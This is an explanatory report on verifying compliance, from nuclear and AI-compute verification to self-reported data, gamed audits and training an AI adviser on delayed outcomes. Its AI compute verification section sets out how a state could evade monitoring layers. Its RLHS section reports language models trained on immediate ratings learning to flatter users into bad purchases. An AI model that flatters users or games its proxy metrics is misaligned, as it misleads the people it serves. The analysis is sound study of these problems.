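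New START, the treaty that limited American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons, expired in February 2026 without a replacement. Under the treaty, each side declared the number, types and locations of its weapons, and the other checked those declarations with satellites and on-site inspections. Baker counts this among the strongest verification systems in nuclear arms control, none of which has had a known major failure. That record is encouraging, but it includes only a few known attempts at serious cheating, and it would not include cheating that went undetected.

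Wan, Miars and colleagues, in *Trust but Quantify*, scored 31 arms control agreements on features such as how much access inspectors get and whether inspections are automatic. New START came second with 56.84 out of 100, just behind its predecessor START I. But its inspections stopped in 2020 because of the pandemic and never resumed, and Russia suspended its participation in 2023. An adviser that used such a score as a proxy would have kept rating the regime highly for years after inspections stopped.

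### Verifying agreements on AI

Several research groups are trying to find ways to verify compliance with agreements that don't yet exist. States might agree, for example, that nobody will widely deploy a powerful AI model until it has passed certain safety tests. To check this, they would need to know what a rival's data centres had been computing, without access to its models or military secrets.

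According to Baker and colleagues, verifiers have to confirm both that declared computing was what the state claimed and that no large-scale computing went undeclared, whether in a known data centre or a hidden one. Their proposal has six layers and covers only work that occupies thousands of AI chips for months.

| Layer | What it would check | What remains unproven |
|---|---|---|
| Security features in AI chips | Protected logs show what the chips ran | Whether states can trust chips that a rival may have altered |
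| Network taps | Data passing between chips match the declared work | Whether analysts can rule out extra, undeclared work from these data |
| Analog sensors | Power use and similar measurements fit the declared total, and trusted computers can reproduce samples of the work | Whether a cheat could design code or data that pass a partial rerun |
| Whistleblower programmes | Staff report violations at declared or secret sites | Whether anyone involved would come forward |
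| Interviews | Staff give consistent accounts of their work | Whether accomplices can lie successfully |
| National intelligence | Spies and intercepted messages reveal violations | How much agencies would find, and whether other states would believe them |

Baker and colleagues argue that each of the six layers, fully built, could verify compliance by itself, and that the layers are largely independent. If each layer had a 30 per cent chance of catching a violation and their failures were unrelated, the six together would catch it 88 per cent of the time. But one evasion could defeat several layers at once. A hidden data centre would have no taps or sensors attached, and a small, loyal staff might defeat whistleblower programmes, interviews and spies. If the three hardware layers succeeded or failed together, and so did the three that depend on people, the combined chance would be only 51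 per cent. With a 5 per cent false-alarm rate in each of six independent layers, an honest state would also set off at least one alarm 26 per cent of the time.

The layers that depend on people could be ready soonest. Baker and colleagues expect that states will be able to get around the hardware layers until engineers have made substantial progress, and many of the devices don't exist yet. Harack, Trager and colleagues similarly judge, in *Verification for International AI Governance*, that states could not verify rules on data-centre computing today but could after five years of serious effort. They expect only limited verification of rules on AI-enabled weapons even then.

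Work published in 2026 has mostly added detail to the design. *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification* (Cankaya, 2026) proposes equipment that engineers could add quickly to existing data centres. Network taps would record the traffic between chips, and separate computers would repeat the declared work to check whether it produced the same results. Each side would supply computers it trusted, and the two sides would compare the results. The working paper is meant to find out where specialists disagree, so it doesn't show that the system would withstand a state trying to defeat it.

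Krawec compared 24 IAEA tools with possible AI equivalents. A public database of news, research papers and chip shipments looked feasible in the short term because it needs nobody's permission. A confidential inventory of every chip in a data centre looked much less feasible because no international body has the power to demand one.

Daley is more doubtful that better technology will solve the problem. Better analytical tools can help monitors find more violations, but they can also help them extract more secrets from the same records. Even modest records of chip use could reveal how often a laboratory runs experiments or how quickly a state could mobilise its computers. A government that fears this will release less data, which leaves more doubt about its compliance, and domestic opponents of the agreement can then demand more intrusive checks.

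The amount of computing is also only a proxy for what an AI system can do. With a more efficient training method, a state could stay under the limit and still build the kind of system the limit was supposed to prevent. Even perfect monitoring would only confirm that the state had obeyed the rule as written. Baker and colleagues accept that someone must separately establish whether a technical rule serves its purpose.

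### What a clean record shows

When inspectors find nothing wrong, the adviser may infer that the partner was probably obeying a stated rule at the depots they visited, at the time they visited. It may extend this inference to the other depots if the inspectors chose which depots to visit at random, and to the following weeks if seals or cameras show that nobody moved the shells.

Inspections and other verification can't establish goodwill. When the IAEA works out how a state could acquire material for a bomb, it makes no judgement about whether the state intends to. Effective inspections, like a large enough penalty clause, also make an opportunist behave like a reliable partner. Clean inspections then don't help distinguish the two, so a ministry that initially considered them equally likely should still do so after a hundred clean inspections.

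The adviser may treat the partner's clean inspection record as proof of loyalty and recommend ending the inspections to save money, or trusting the partner with technology that nobody will inspect. To avoid this, developers could have it store each result with the rule being checked, the sites, the dates and the chance that inspectors would have noticed a breach. An entry might read: "Depots 3 and 7 held the declared number of shells on 4 March; inspectors had a 20 per cent chance of finding a single empty depot."

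## What happens when self-reported figures are replaced by independent measurement?

Inspectors can count a partner's shells only while the partner lets them in. A ministry can measure some things without permission, for example by reading another country's customs records or buying satellite images. It can also pay for measurements by people the partner cannot choose or dismiss. Economists have compared self-reported figures with independent ones in several settings where someone benefited from a favourable figure. In the four cases below, the self-reports were too favourable, but only one case gives good evidence that independent measurement also improved conduct.

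### How far self-reports drift

In 2000 the GAVI Alliance, which funds vaccination in poor countries, began offering eligible African governments a fixed payment for each additional child who received a third dose of the diphtheria, tetanus and pertussis vaccine (DTP3). The blog Malaria Matters gives the rate as $20 per child. GAVI counted the children using the governments' own administrative reports.

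Sandefur and Glassman (2015), in *The Political Economy of Bad Data*, compared such reports with household surveys, whose results did not determine the payments. Their summary in the Center for Global Development's *Why African Stats Are Often Wrong* attributes a 5 per cent overestimate of DTP3 coverage across 41 African countries to the payments. GAVI was paying for increases, and a 5 per cent overestimate of coverage can inflate the reported increase by much more than 5 per cent. If true coverage rises from 60 to 65 per cent and the government reports a figure 5 per cent too high, the reported increase is about 8 points instead of 5. An earlier study in *The Lancet* found a much bigger gap in countries receiving this support. Surveys indicated that 7.4 million children had been immunised, while the official figure was nearly 14 million, according to HealthDay's *Independent Audit of Global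 Child Immunizations Urged*.

The payments probably don't explain all of the difference between official and survey coverage. Across 71 more recent surveys, official coverage exceeded survey coverage by about as much for four other vaccines as for DTP3. Poor record-keeping could inflate every vaccine's figures.

A government may also pass on a false figure without knowing it. Sandefur and Glassman found that official statistics on primary schooling exaggerated enrolment, and they trace this to front-line providers misleading their governments. When countries abolished school fees and began paying schools for each pupil, the gap between official and survey figures grew by roughly 10 percentage points. A ministry that finds a false figure in its partner's report therefore can't assume that the partner's leaders meant to deceive it.

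China's central government rewarded local governments for meeting pollution targets while they reported their own results, which gave them an incentive to under-report (VoxDev, *Technology as a tool for governance*, 2020). The government later automated the monitoring, with cities switching on different days. In *Can Technology Solve the Principal-Agent Problem?*, Greenstone, He and colleagues (2022) made 654 comparisons of readings just before and just after a switch. Reported levels of PM10, airborne particles up to 10 micrometres across, immediately rose by 35 per cent and stayed higher. Real pollution is unlikely to have jumped each time a city changed its equipment, so the increase is strong evidence of earlier under-reporting and implies that the old figures were about 26 per cent too low.

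Greenstone and colleagues found more under-reporting in poorer cities and in more polluted ones. Multiplying every old reading by 1.35 would therefore have overstated pollution in cities that had reported accurately and still understated it in those that had under-reported the most.

Checking a national economy is harder because no instrument measures GDP directly. In *How Much Should We Trust the Dictator's GDP Growth Estimates?*, Martinez (2022) compared reported GDP growth with satellite measurements of night-time light in 184 countries from 1992 to 2013. Places tend to become brighter as their economies grow. He found that the same increase in light accompanied more reported growth in autocracies than in democracies, which suggests that autocracies overstate annual growth by about 35 per cent. The Becker Friedman Institute's summary of the study gives the example of 2 per cent growth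 reported as 2.7 per cent. Over twenty years, an economy that grew by 49 per cent would be reported as having grown by 70 per cent.

This method assumes that, without manipulation, light and GDP would have the same relationship under both kinds of government. That assumption could fail if autocracies favour industries that produce a lot of output but little light. The April 2018 draft of Martinez's *How Much Should We Trust the Dictator's GDP Estimates?* tests this by splitting GDP into its components. The excess appears in investment and government spending, which rely on official estimates, but not in private consumption, exports or imports, which can be partly checked against household surveys or trading partners' figures. It is also larger in the year before an election. A difference in industries would not easily produce that pattern, so manipulation is the better explanation. But the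 estimate is an average across a group of countries, so the adviser can't just deduct a quarter of any particular autocrat's reported growth.

### When measurement changes conduct

None of these three studies shows that the party sending the false figures later behaved better. The surveys exposed inflated vaccination counts, but an undated article from the Center for Global Development reports little evidence that the data have improved overall in recent years. Automated monitoring in China led people to search online more often for face masks and air filters, which they presumably would have done earlier if they had known how bad the air was. But a sudden jump in readings on the day of a switch can't show whether factories later polluted less. Martinez compared past published statistics and found that the discrepancy didn't disappear as governments revised their GDP data.

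The strongest evidence of a change in conduct comes from the Indian state of Gujarat, where industrial plants with high pollution potential must submit an annual environmental audit. Each plant normally chose and paid its own auditor. In *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) randomly selected about half of 473 plants and worked with the state regulator to change this arrangement for them.

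The researchers assigned auditors to these plants at random and paid them a flat 45,000 rupees (about $900) from a central fund. Other plants paid their auditors around 24,000 rupees, although a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common type, cost roughly 40,000. Some auditors had evidently been reporting measurements they never took. Independent engineers made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20 per cent of the new auditors' readings. In the second year the researchers paid the most accurate half of the auditors 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

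Under the old system, auditors reported that 7 per cent of plants exceeded the legal limit for suspended particles, but repeat measurements found that 59 per cent did. Most of the false readings were just inside the limit, presumably because these attract less attention than very low ones. Auditors placed 73 per cent of plants between three quarters of the limit and the limit itself, where only 19 per cent belonged.

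Across all the pollutants, the new arrangements cut false reports of compliance by about 80 per cent. The same audit firms reported more honestly at plants in the reformed group than at the others, so the improvement didn't come just from hiring better auditors. But auditors working under the new arrangements still reported 39 per cent of plants as just inside the particle limit, while the repeat measurements found 14 per cent there.

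Around six months after the last audits, Duflo and colleagues measured emissions at both groups of plants. Average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower in the reformed group, mostly because of cleaner wastewater. This estimated reduction depends partly on a few very dirty plants in the comparison group, and it falls to between 0.11 and 0.14 if extreme readings are given less weight. The share of readings within the legal limits rose by less than 3 percentage points, which could be due to chance. The dirtiest plants had cut their pollution considerably but were still above the limit, and the rest had barely changed.

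That fits the way the regulator punished violations. It reserved its harshest penalties for plants far above the limit, and in the year before the experiment it had cut off the water or electricity of about one plant in ten. Accurate reports therefore put the worst polluters at risk of severe penalties. A ministry that bought better data but gave every partner the same market access would have no reason to expect a similar response.

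The experiment tested all the reforms together, so it can't show how much each one contributed. Reported pollution rose sharply when accuracy bonuses began, which suggests that they helped, but the researchers introduced the bonuses for all the reformed auditors at once. Random repeat visits would also be less effective if plants could still replace an auditor whose reports they disliked.

### How counterparties attack the instrument

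The Gujarat auditors arranged their visits in advance. Duflo and colleagues note that a plant could therefore run its pollution controls or reduce its boiler load on the day. Suppose a filter costs 1 unit per day to run, the plant operates 300 days a year, and the auditor announces three visits. Running the filter only for the visits costs 3 units, compared with 300 for running it every operating day. The plant would then look clean even to an honest auditor with a perfectly accurate instrument. Unannounced visits make this trick much less useful.

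Satellites with predictable schedules create the same opportunity. If one photographs a port every fifth day at a known time, a ship that should not be there can stay for four days between passes. If the ministry buys the same number of images but chooses the days at random, so that each day has a one-in-five chance of being photographed, the ship has only about a 41 per cent chance of avoiding every photograph during those four days. Buying from several operators makes the timing harder to predict, as long as the partner can't find out which images the ministry orders.

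A counterparty can also exploit the placement of instruments. If a city has ten equally polluted districts and sensors in only two, officials who halve pollution in those two districts lower the reported average by 50 per cent but the true average by 10. They might get the same reported figure without any clean-up if they can choose unusually clean sites for the sensors. Automatic reporting stops an official from typing in a lower number, but it doesn't prevent either tactic. Someone other than the officials has to choose the sites, and occasional readings elsewhere can show whether the fixed sensors are still representative.

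Tampering with the instrument is riskier because it leaves physical evidence, and seals or a second sensor can reveal it. A dummy, such as the fake fuel assemblies on the IAEA's list of concealment methods, is harder to detect from a photograph because the camera accurately records a fake object.

A counterparty that can't practically exaggerate independently measured figures can exaggerate ones that nobody else measures. In the Harris School of Public Policy's *Q&A Luis Martinez Exposes Way Dictators Exaggerate Economic Performance* (2022), Martinez said that autocratic governments avoid inflating figures that others can validate, such as trade, and concentrate on public investment and government consumption. An adviser that replaced half its inputs with independent data should therefore be more suspicious of the other half.

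Even a measure that nobody has manipulated can be inaccurate. *Illuminating the Global South* (Chiovelli, Michalopoulos and colleagues, 2025) corrects night-light data for three problems. Older sensors could not distinguish between very bright places, light spilled into neighbouring areas of the image, and readings from successive satellites were not directly comparable. The corrected series predicts local development better than the raw one, particularly over time and at fine spatial scales. Without such corrections, an adviser might mistake a change in readings caused by a new satellite for rapid economic growth.

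Night lights have also been reliable partly because governments had little reason to fake them. If a lender or a ministry began rewarding brightness, officials could easily raise it by leaving the street lamps on all night. Martinez's results for 1992 to 2013 can't show how reliable the measure would be under those incentives.

### When forgery gets cheaper

Generative AI lowers the cost of producing false invoices, delivery photographs, inspection reports and satellite-style images. Suppose an opportunist needs 50 documents to support a false claim that it delivered some equipment, and would gain 5,000 if believed. If a skilled forger charges 200 per document, the deception costs 10,000 and isn't worthwhile. If software and a little editing reduce the price to 2 per document, the deception costs only 100.

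When more opportunists forge a document, it becomes weaker evidence of reliability, even if it looks the same as before. Suppose every reliable partner can supply the file, and at first one opportunist in twenty forges it. A ministry that starts at even odds should put the probability that the partner is reliable at 95 per cent after seeing the file. Once eight opportunists in ten forge it, that probability should fall to 56 per cent, but an adviser trained on the old cases would still answer 95 per cent.

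More documents don't necessarily help, because one person can ask a model for an invoice, a packing list and a photograph that agree with one another. Similarly, a claim that appears on hundreds of websites, such as those of the Pravda network, may have a single origin. GDI's tests showed that language models readily repeat pro-Kremlin claims when there is little mainstream coverage.

When photographs are easy to forge, honest partners are hurt too, because an adviser that learns to distrust all photographs will ignore the real ones. A partner caught by a genuine image can also claim that it is fake.

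The ministry can protect some evidence by controlling where it comes from. If it buys an image directly from the satellite operator, a forger has to compromise the operator, which is much harder than making a convincing picture. A digital signature can confirm that a file came from the operator's system and hasn't been altered since, but not that the tanks in the picture are real. Physical tricks, such as dummies and well-timed convoys, still cost as much as they did, while forging a document that the partner hands over comes to cost almost nothing.

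Developers should therefore regularly update the adviser's estimate of the cost of faking evidence, rather than set it once in the code. That cost helps determine how much weight each kind of evidence deserves, and it can fall quickly even if partners and stakes stay the same. To track it, the ministry could apply Gujarat's repeat checks to documents by choosing 100 invoices at random each year and confirming them directly with the buyers or their banks. If it found two false invoices last year and twelve this year, the adviser should rely less on invoices. The sample has to include invoices that look ordinary, because checking only suspicious ones would miss the best forgeries.

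Independent measures need the same treatment, and some are too slow or expensive to use all the time. For immunisation, Countdown to 2030 (2025) points out that household surveys are infrequent and often rely on outside funding. A ministry can still use a slow, careful measure to check a fast one, then correct the fast one for any bias it finds until the next check.

### Replacing the partner's own reports

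The ministry's original index relied partly on what the partner reported about itself. Trade usually has a second record, because one country's exports are another's imports. Statisticians call the other country's record mirror statistics. If the partner overstates its purchases from the ministry's country, the ministry can check its own customs data. For trade with third countries, it can ask the partner's other trading partners.

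Suppose the partner has promised to buy less from a rival power. It reports imports of 40 from the rival, while the rival reports exports of 90 to the partner. Import values usually include freight and insurance and export values usually don't, so those costs should make the partner's figure higher. But the goods may have passed through the partner's ports on their way elsewhere, and the two customs services may have recorded different destinations. The rival might also exaggerate its sales to damage the alliance. Mirror statistics, such as the rival's export figure, are independent of the partner, but the country that compiles them may have its own reasons to mislead.

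The ministry can then look for the ships. Large vessels broadcast their identity and position, and commercial services collect the signals. These signals are still partly self-reported, because they come from equipment on board that a crew can switch off or feed with false information. A satellite image of the vessel or a record from the destination port provides a better check. The table lists some replacements the ministry could make.

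| What the partner reports | Independent source | Innocent reason for a mismatch | How the partner could respond |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purchases from the ministry's country | The ministry's own customs records | Goods crossed the border after the quarter ended | Buy before the scoring date and return or resell the goods later |
| Trade with the rival | Trade statistics from the rival and other countries | Freight costs, or goods in transit to another country | Route purchases through an intermediary in a third country |
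| Ships' cargoes and destinations | Position signals, satellite images and foreign port records | Gaps in signal coverage | Switch off the signal or transfer cargo at sea |
| Progress on a promised naval port | Images bought directly from several satellite operators | Cloud, or an out-of-date image | Build visible structures and leave out the equipment inside |

These sources support one another only if the partner can't fake them all with a single deception. A port record and a customs entry may both come from one false cargo declaration. An image of the ship or the buyer's bank record would be a more useful second source, because the partner would need a separate deception to fake it.

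Some commitments will still have no outside record. Satellites can't count shells in a closed depot, and Martinez's evidence suggests that a partner might exaggerate most where such records are missing. A partner that hires its own firm to certify the depots has an incentive to choose a lenient one. Following the Gujarat model, the ministry could choose the firm, pay it from a common fund, and have another team repeat some of the counts without warning, though the partner would still have to admit both teams.

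The changeover could mislead the adviser. If a partner's self-reported score was 80 last quarter and its first independent score is 65, its conduct appears to have worsened sharply, although the true score may have been 65 all along. Chinese cities' readings jumped similarly when monitoring became automatic. The ministry could collect both scores for several quarters before changing any partner's access, so that the adviser learns the size of each partner's gap. The ministry should keep the reason for the independent measurements secret until it has enough data. Otherwise, the partner may start reporting more honestly during the comparison, which would make its earlier self-reports look more honest than they were.

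## Can the adviser be judged on outcomes years later?

Developers could score the adviser on a lagged outcome, which is a result observed long after the advice. This makes gaming harder, because a partner can arrange a summit in a few weeks but has to honour its commitments for five years to build a five-year record of doing so. However, it also leaves the adviser with very little to learn from, and most ways of speeding up its learning bring back measures that a partner can game.

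### Why a long wait deters an opportunist

Suppose the ministry grants a concession worth G only after T years of good conduct. Behaving well costs an opportunist g a year, perhaps because it has to turn down offers from a rival power. The opportunist also discounts the future, so that a benefit next year is worth only δ times as much as the same benefit today. If it pays g at the start of each year, the total cost in today's terms is g(1 + δ + … + δ^(T−1)), which equals g(1 − δ^T)/(1 − δ). Gaming therefore pays only if

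δ^T·G > g(1 − δ^T)/(1 − δ).

With G at 10, g at 2 and δ at 0.9, an opportunist gains from gaming if the wait is three years, because the discounted concession is worth 7.3 and only 5.4 is lost through good conduct. At four years the figures are 6.6 and 6.9, so gaming is no longer worthwhile. Deterring it would take a wait of seven years if G were 20, or five years if G were still 10 but the opportunist were more patient, with δ at 0.95.

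The wait separates the two types because a reliable partner gives up little or nothing by behaving well. It works like an installment cost that is high only for the opportunist. But the reliable partner also has to wait, and if it discounts at the same rate, a concession worth 10 today is worth only 6.6 to it when it comes after four years.

Deterrence also requires that the opportunist have to behave well for the whole period. If a single gesture costing 2 today could secure the concession, gaming would still be worthwhile with a fifteen-year wait, and the ministry would have to wait sixteen years to deter it. Similarly, the stability index on the last day of year five is a poor lagged outcome because a partner could ignore the index until the final quarter. The number of commitments the partner had kept over the five years would be a better one.

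*Learning in Stackelberg Games with Non-myopic Agents* (Haghtalab, Lykouris and colleagues, 2022) derives a more general limit. An agent interacts repeatedly with a learning algorithm and can earn between 0 and 1 in each round. If a third party hides the agent's actions from the algorithm for D rounds, the agent will sacrifice at most δ^D/(1 − δ) in any round to mislead it. When δ is 0.9, the delay must be 44 rounds to bring this below 0.1. The delay must be this long because one misleading act might influence the algorithm in every round after the delay.

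All of this assumes the partner has to wait for its reward. If the ministry grants access immediately and only the adviser's score comes later, a partner that misbehaves in year three damages that score but keeps the access it has already had. The adviser may learn to treat later partners differently, but that doesn't deter this one.

### The day after the score

A partner that knows the scoring date can behave well until then and defect the next day. The adviser still gets the top score for recommending the concession, which trains it to treat a few good years as a sign of loyalty. Repeating the scoring on known dates gives only limited protection. If the ministry scores its partner every fifth year, and each score covers only that year's conduct, the partner can misbehave in the other four years and still pass every time.

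Random dates remove this opportunity. Suppose access is worth 4 a year to the partner if it misbehaves and 2 if it behaves well, and failing a score ends its access permanently. Behaving well indefinitely is worth 20 in today's terms. If there is a one-in-five chance of a score each year, misbehaving until caught is worth only about 14, so the partner behaves. Any annual chance above one in nine would be enough to make it behave. With a one-in-five chance, the ministry takes the same number of scores on average as with the five-year schedule.

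Field evidence also suggests that predictability helps people evade checks. *Enforcing Regulation Under Illicit Adaptation* (2018) varied how inspectors monitored vendors selling hake. It reports that vendors hid their fish about 3.5 times as often when visits were both frequent and predictable as under any other arrangement. Frequent visits gave vendors more chances to learn the schedule.

But a random date for the first score deters gaming slightly less than a fixed one. If the first score has a 25 per cent chance of coming each year, the average wait is four years, yet gaming is worthwhile again, with an expected benefit of 6.9 against a cost of 6.2, because the opportunist might get its concession after only a year. The ministry could avoid this by setting a minimum wait of four years and choosing random dates after that.

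### Which advice caused the outcome?

Credit assignment is the problem of working out which earlier decisions caused a later result. *From Outcomes to Steps* (2026) gives an example from tests of language models, in which early commands change files the model needs later. Each command has a simple immediate effect, but its importance becomes clear only after several more steps.

A ministry that receives advice every quarter will have acted on 20 recommendations before a five-year outcome arrives. To see how much this matters, imagine that each recommendation is a random choice between a generous option and a tough one, that each generous choice changes the outcome by the same amount e, and that nothing else affects it. Developers can estimate the effect of one choice by comparing the average outcome when the adviser was generous in that quarter with the average when it was tough. The other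 choices vary too, which blurs the comparison. With n choices and N episodes (complete runs from first advice to final outcome), the standard error of the estimate is

e√((n − 1)/N).

For the effect to be twice its standard error, N must be 4(n − 1), which is 4 episodes for two choices and 76 for twenty. The number of episodes needed therefore grows roughly in proportion to n. In this idealised case, a regression that estimated all twenty effects together could work with fewer episodes, but it would still need at least 21. Elections, wars and changes in oil prices would raise both numbers.

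A five-year lag gives only two non-overlapping outcomes per partner in a decade. Thirty partners would provide 60, still short of 76, and combining them assumes that generosity has the same effect in every country. The ministry could start a new five-year window every year, but consecutive windows would share four of their five years, so each would add much less information than a separate window. By the end of a window, the partner may have a new government, the rival power may have stopped making offers, and developers will probably have replaced the model that gave the advice.

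Some of the outcomes may also be uninformative, because the ministry can't observe whether an ally would turn up in a war if there is no war. If each partner has a 5 per cent chance per year of facing a crisis that tests the alliance, only about seven of the ministry's thirty partners will face one within five years. The others will have clean records whether they are reliable or not.

### Learning while results are pending

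An adviser can keep advising while it waits for outcomes, storing each recommendation with the information it had at the time and updating its policy when the result comes in. *Online Learning under Delayed Feedback* (Joulani, György and Szepesvári, 2013) analyses how delay affects regret, which is roughly how much worse a learner does than if it had made the best fixed choice from the start. Delay adds to the regret when a stable random process produces the outcomes, but multiplies it when an adversary can choose them.

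The most intuitive explanation for the difference is that late feedback about a stable world is still accurate when it arrives, whereas an adversary may have changed tactics by then. A counterparty that games the adviser moves the ministry closer to the adversarial case. An opportunist that finds a weakness in the adviser can exploit it for 20 quarterly recommendations before the first five-year result comes back. If all thirty partners find the same weakness, they can exploit it across 600 recommendations in that time.

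The delay that weakens the incentive to mislead the adviser therefore also slows its learning. Haghtalab and colleagues describe a simple method that runs D copies of a learning algorithm in parallel so that none reacts too soon, but this can multiply the guaranteed limit on regret by D. They found more efficient methods for several kinds of game. These methods still have to wait for the delayed information, so developers who can't wait that long may look for something they can measure earlier.

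### Predicting the outcome from early signs

A surrogate index is a prediction of a long-term outcome from several short-term ones. Developers use old cases, in which they know both the short-term and long-term outcomes, to estimate how the short-term outcomes predict the long-term one. They then predict the long-term outcome for each new case, in which they know who received the treatment but have only the short-term outcomes so far. Finally, they compare the average prediction for those who received the treatment with the average for those who didn't.

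The ministry might find in its old records that each extra joint exercise was associated with 0.4 more points on a five-year measure of loyalty, and each extra month of shared fuel stocks with 1.5 more. If a new support package leads to three more exercises and two more months of fuel, the index predicts a long-term effect of 3 × 0.4 + 2 × 1.5 = 4.2 points. The ministry can calculate this after one year instead of five.

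Athey, Chetty and colleagues (2025), in *The Surrogate Index*, set out three assumptions that make the estimate valid:

- Unconfoundedness means that, after adjusting for characteristics known beforehand, receiving the treatment is unrelated to how a case would have turned out. Random assignment ensures this.
- Surrogacy means that the treatment affects the long-term outcome only through the early signs.
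- Comparability means that the same early signs predict the same outcome in the old cases and the new ones.

They tested the method on a job-training programme in California. They set aside the long-term results from one site, Riverside, and used data from three other sites to build an index that predicted later employment from early employment, earnings and welfare receipt. Six quarters of data were enough to give estimates close to the programme's actual effect over nine years, with standard errors 35 per cent smaller. But the test didn't involve gaming, because the index didn't yet exist and trainees had no reason to take jobs just to distort its estimates.

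A partner would have such a reason. If it holds three extra exercises only to impress the ministry, the index rises by 1.2 points even though the partner is no more loyal. This violates comparability, because exercises no longer predict what they did in the old records. The method also sets the weights from past data without accounting for how easily a partner can fake each sign. Frankel and Kartik use their model to warn against this mistake.

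Online platforms have had the same problem with their own staff. *Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026) collected the views of 26 experts from 15 platforms and four universities. One expert gave the example of a service where people's use after 7 days has predicted their use after 60. A team may try to raise the 7-day figure by sending users a notification every seven days, and the figure then stops predicting 60-day use. The ministry's adviser could do much the same by recommending extra exercises just before somebody calculates the index.

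Even without gaming, a surrogate can improve while the long-term outcome gets worse, which statisticians call the surrogate paradox. The experts thought this was rare, but Sigerson and colleagues give several examples. In one, Facebook removed some of its quality controls, including one against clickbait, for a random group of users. After a month the group was more active by most measures, but after two years it was less active. *Nonparametric Jackknife Instrumental Variable Estimation and Confounding Robust Surrogate Indices* (2024) shows how hidden common causes can contribute to the paradox. For example, friendliness may lead a government both to hold more exercises and to stay loyal, and the index would then count the effect of friendliness as an effect of the exercises.

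High overall accuracy can hide these errors. *Evaluating the Surrogate Index as a Decision-Making Tool* (2023) compared index predictions with two-month results in 200 tests at Netflix, and the two agreed about 95 per cent of the time. But about 79 per cent of the two-month results showed no clear effect, so always predicting "no clear effect" would have been right about 79 per cent of the time. Of the changes Netflix would have launched based on the index, 79 per cent also passed on the two-month result. The index identified only 65 per cent of the changes that passed at two months. A ministry predicting five years ahead would have far fewer cases and a counterparty working against it.

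A surrogate index can still be much better than an arbitrary early measure. *Targeting for long-term outcomes* (2020) found that index-based estimates soon became indistinguishable from estimates based on revenue over 18 months. A policy trained on revenue from the first one to six months did not detectably improve on existing practice. Developers should therefore prefer an index to a single early figure, but discount each sign more the more easily a partner can produce it. They also need some real long-term results to check the index against. Sigerson and colleagues conclude that there is no substitute for a well-run long-term experiment.

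### Dividing up the final score

Machine-learning researchers have tried to solve credit assignment more directly, by dividing the final score among the decisions that led to it. *RUDDER* (Arjona-Medina, Gillhofer and colleagues, 2018) explains why standard methods struggle with long delays. Temporal-difference learning updates the estimated value of each step using the estimate for the next, so information about the final result has to pass back through the steps in between. The paper proves that the number of updates needed to correct an error can grow exponentially with the number of steps. Monte Carlo learning gives every step the whole final result, so the estimate for an early decision is also affected by random events that happened later.

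RUDDER trains a neural network on completed episodes to predict, at every step, the final score. The reward for each step is then the change in the prediction. Suppose the network predicts a final score of 50 when the ministry first grants access. The prediction rises to 60 when the partner agrees to joint patrols, falls to 35 when it refuses to share fuel in an emergency, and the actual score is 40. RUDDER assigns 50 to the first step, then +10, −25 and a final correction of +5. These add up to 40, so the total reward is unchanged. Arjona-Medina and colleagues prove that the best policies also stay the same. The adviser can learn much more quickly that the emergency mattered.

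In three artificial tasks, RUDDER learned significantly faster than the alternatives, and its advantage grew with the delay. Results were more mixed on 52 Atari video games, where it learned faster than a standard method on 32 and achieved higher final scores on 29. The gains were clearest on games where rewards came late. Arjona-Medina and colleagues warn that mistakes in RUDDER's predictions can create spurious rewards. *Episodic Return Decomposition by Difference of Implicitly Assigned Sub-Trajectory Reward* (2023) describes a later approach that avoids such predictions by giving every step an equal share of the final score, but equal shares don't directly show which step mattered.

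RUDDER can learn from thousands of completed video games in a short time, but the ministry would have to wait five years for each completed episode. To avoid the wait, developers might use the network's predictions to reward the adviser in unfinished episodes. The guarantee would then no longer apply, because the final correction wouldn't have arrived. The network would have become a surrogate index, and a partner that knew an agreement on patrols raised the prediction by 10 could sign one with no intention of sending ships. Developers would subtract the undeserved 10 points four years later, after the adviser had learned to reward every partner that signed.

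Attaching rewards to intermediate checks has a similar weakness. *The Critical Horizon* (2026) treats the final outcome as the last inspection and adds earlier ones at chosen times, so that a learner has to assign credit over shorter periods. But if the ministry rewards good results at the earlier inspections, it also shortens the opportunist's wait. In the original example, delaying a concession of 10 for four years was enough to deter gaming. If the ministry instead pays 5 after two years and 5 after four, the opportunist can behave for two years at a cost of 3.8, collect a payment worth 4.05 and leave.

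### Simulated hindsight

Developers often train language models on ratings that people give immediately after reading an answer. A rater who hasn't seen the consequences has to guess them, and a model can raise its rating by making the rater more optimistic. *RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) proposes showing raters a simulated outcome first. A user acts on the model's advice, a second model (the world model) simulates what happens next, and the rater judges the advice after seeing that outcome.

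The method works even if the world model makes mistakes, as long as the advice can't influence those mistakes. Developers can ensure this by keeping the conversation out of the world model's input. An adviser that falsely praises a product may still persuade the user to buy it, but the praise doesn't make the simulated product better, so the adviser gains nothing by exaggerating.

Liang and colleagues trained shopping assistants with both methods and tested them on 200 people. Each participant had a requirement, such as a television with 8K resolution, and had to ask the assistant about the products. Participants rated the assistant after deciding whether to buy. They rated it again after the buyers had learned whether their product met the requirement. The true utility was −1 for an unsuitable purchase, 0 for no purchase, and up to 1 for a suitable one, depending on the price.

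| | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on simulated hindsight |
|---|---|---|
| Rating before the outcome (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after the outcome (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

The immediate ratings were almost identical, so developers who looked only at those would have missed a large difference in the quality of the advice. This is good evidence that judging advice in hindsight can stop an adviser from learning to flatter its users. A ministry could have its officials judge advice this way if they would otherwise reward confident and welcome predictions about a partner.

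A partner can still game the world model when the adviser is judged in hindsight. In the shopping experiment, the simulation could draw on the products' fixed features. An ally's future decisions are unknown, so the world model would have to predict them from the ally's past conduct. If a partner has filled that record with summits and easy votes, the world model may simulate five years of loyalty, and the rater will approve of the generous advice. The adviser didn't cause this error, but training will still teach it to be generous towards similar partners. Liang and colleagues acknowledge that complex processes with many stages will need more adaptive simulations.

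### Long delays in language-model training

*Future-as-Label* (2026) takes the opposite approach, training language models to predict real events and rewarding them once the events are resolved. This improved both their accuracy and how well their stated probabilities matched reality. The method assumes that the model does not affect the outcomes. That is reasonable for a forecaster whose predictions nobody acts on, but a partner's conduct may depend on whether the adviser recommended access and on what the partner thinks the adviser rewards.

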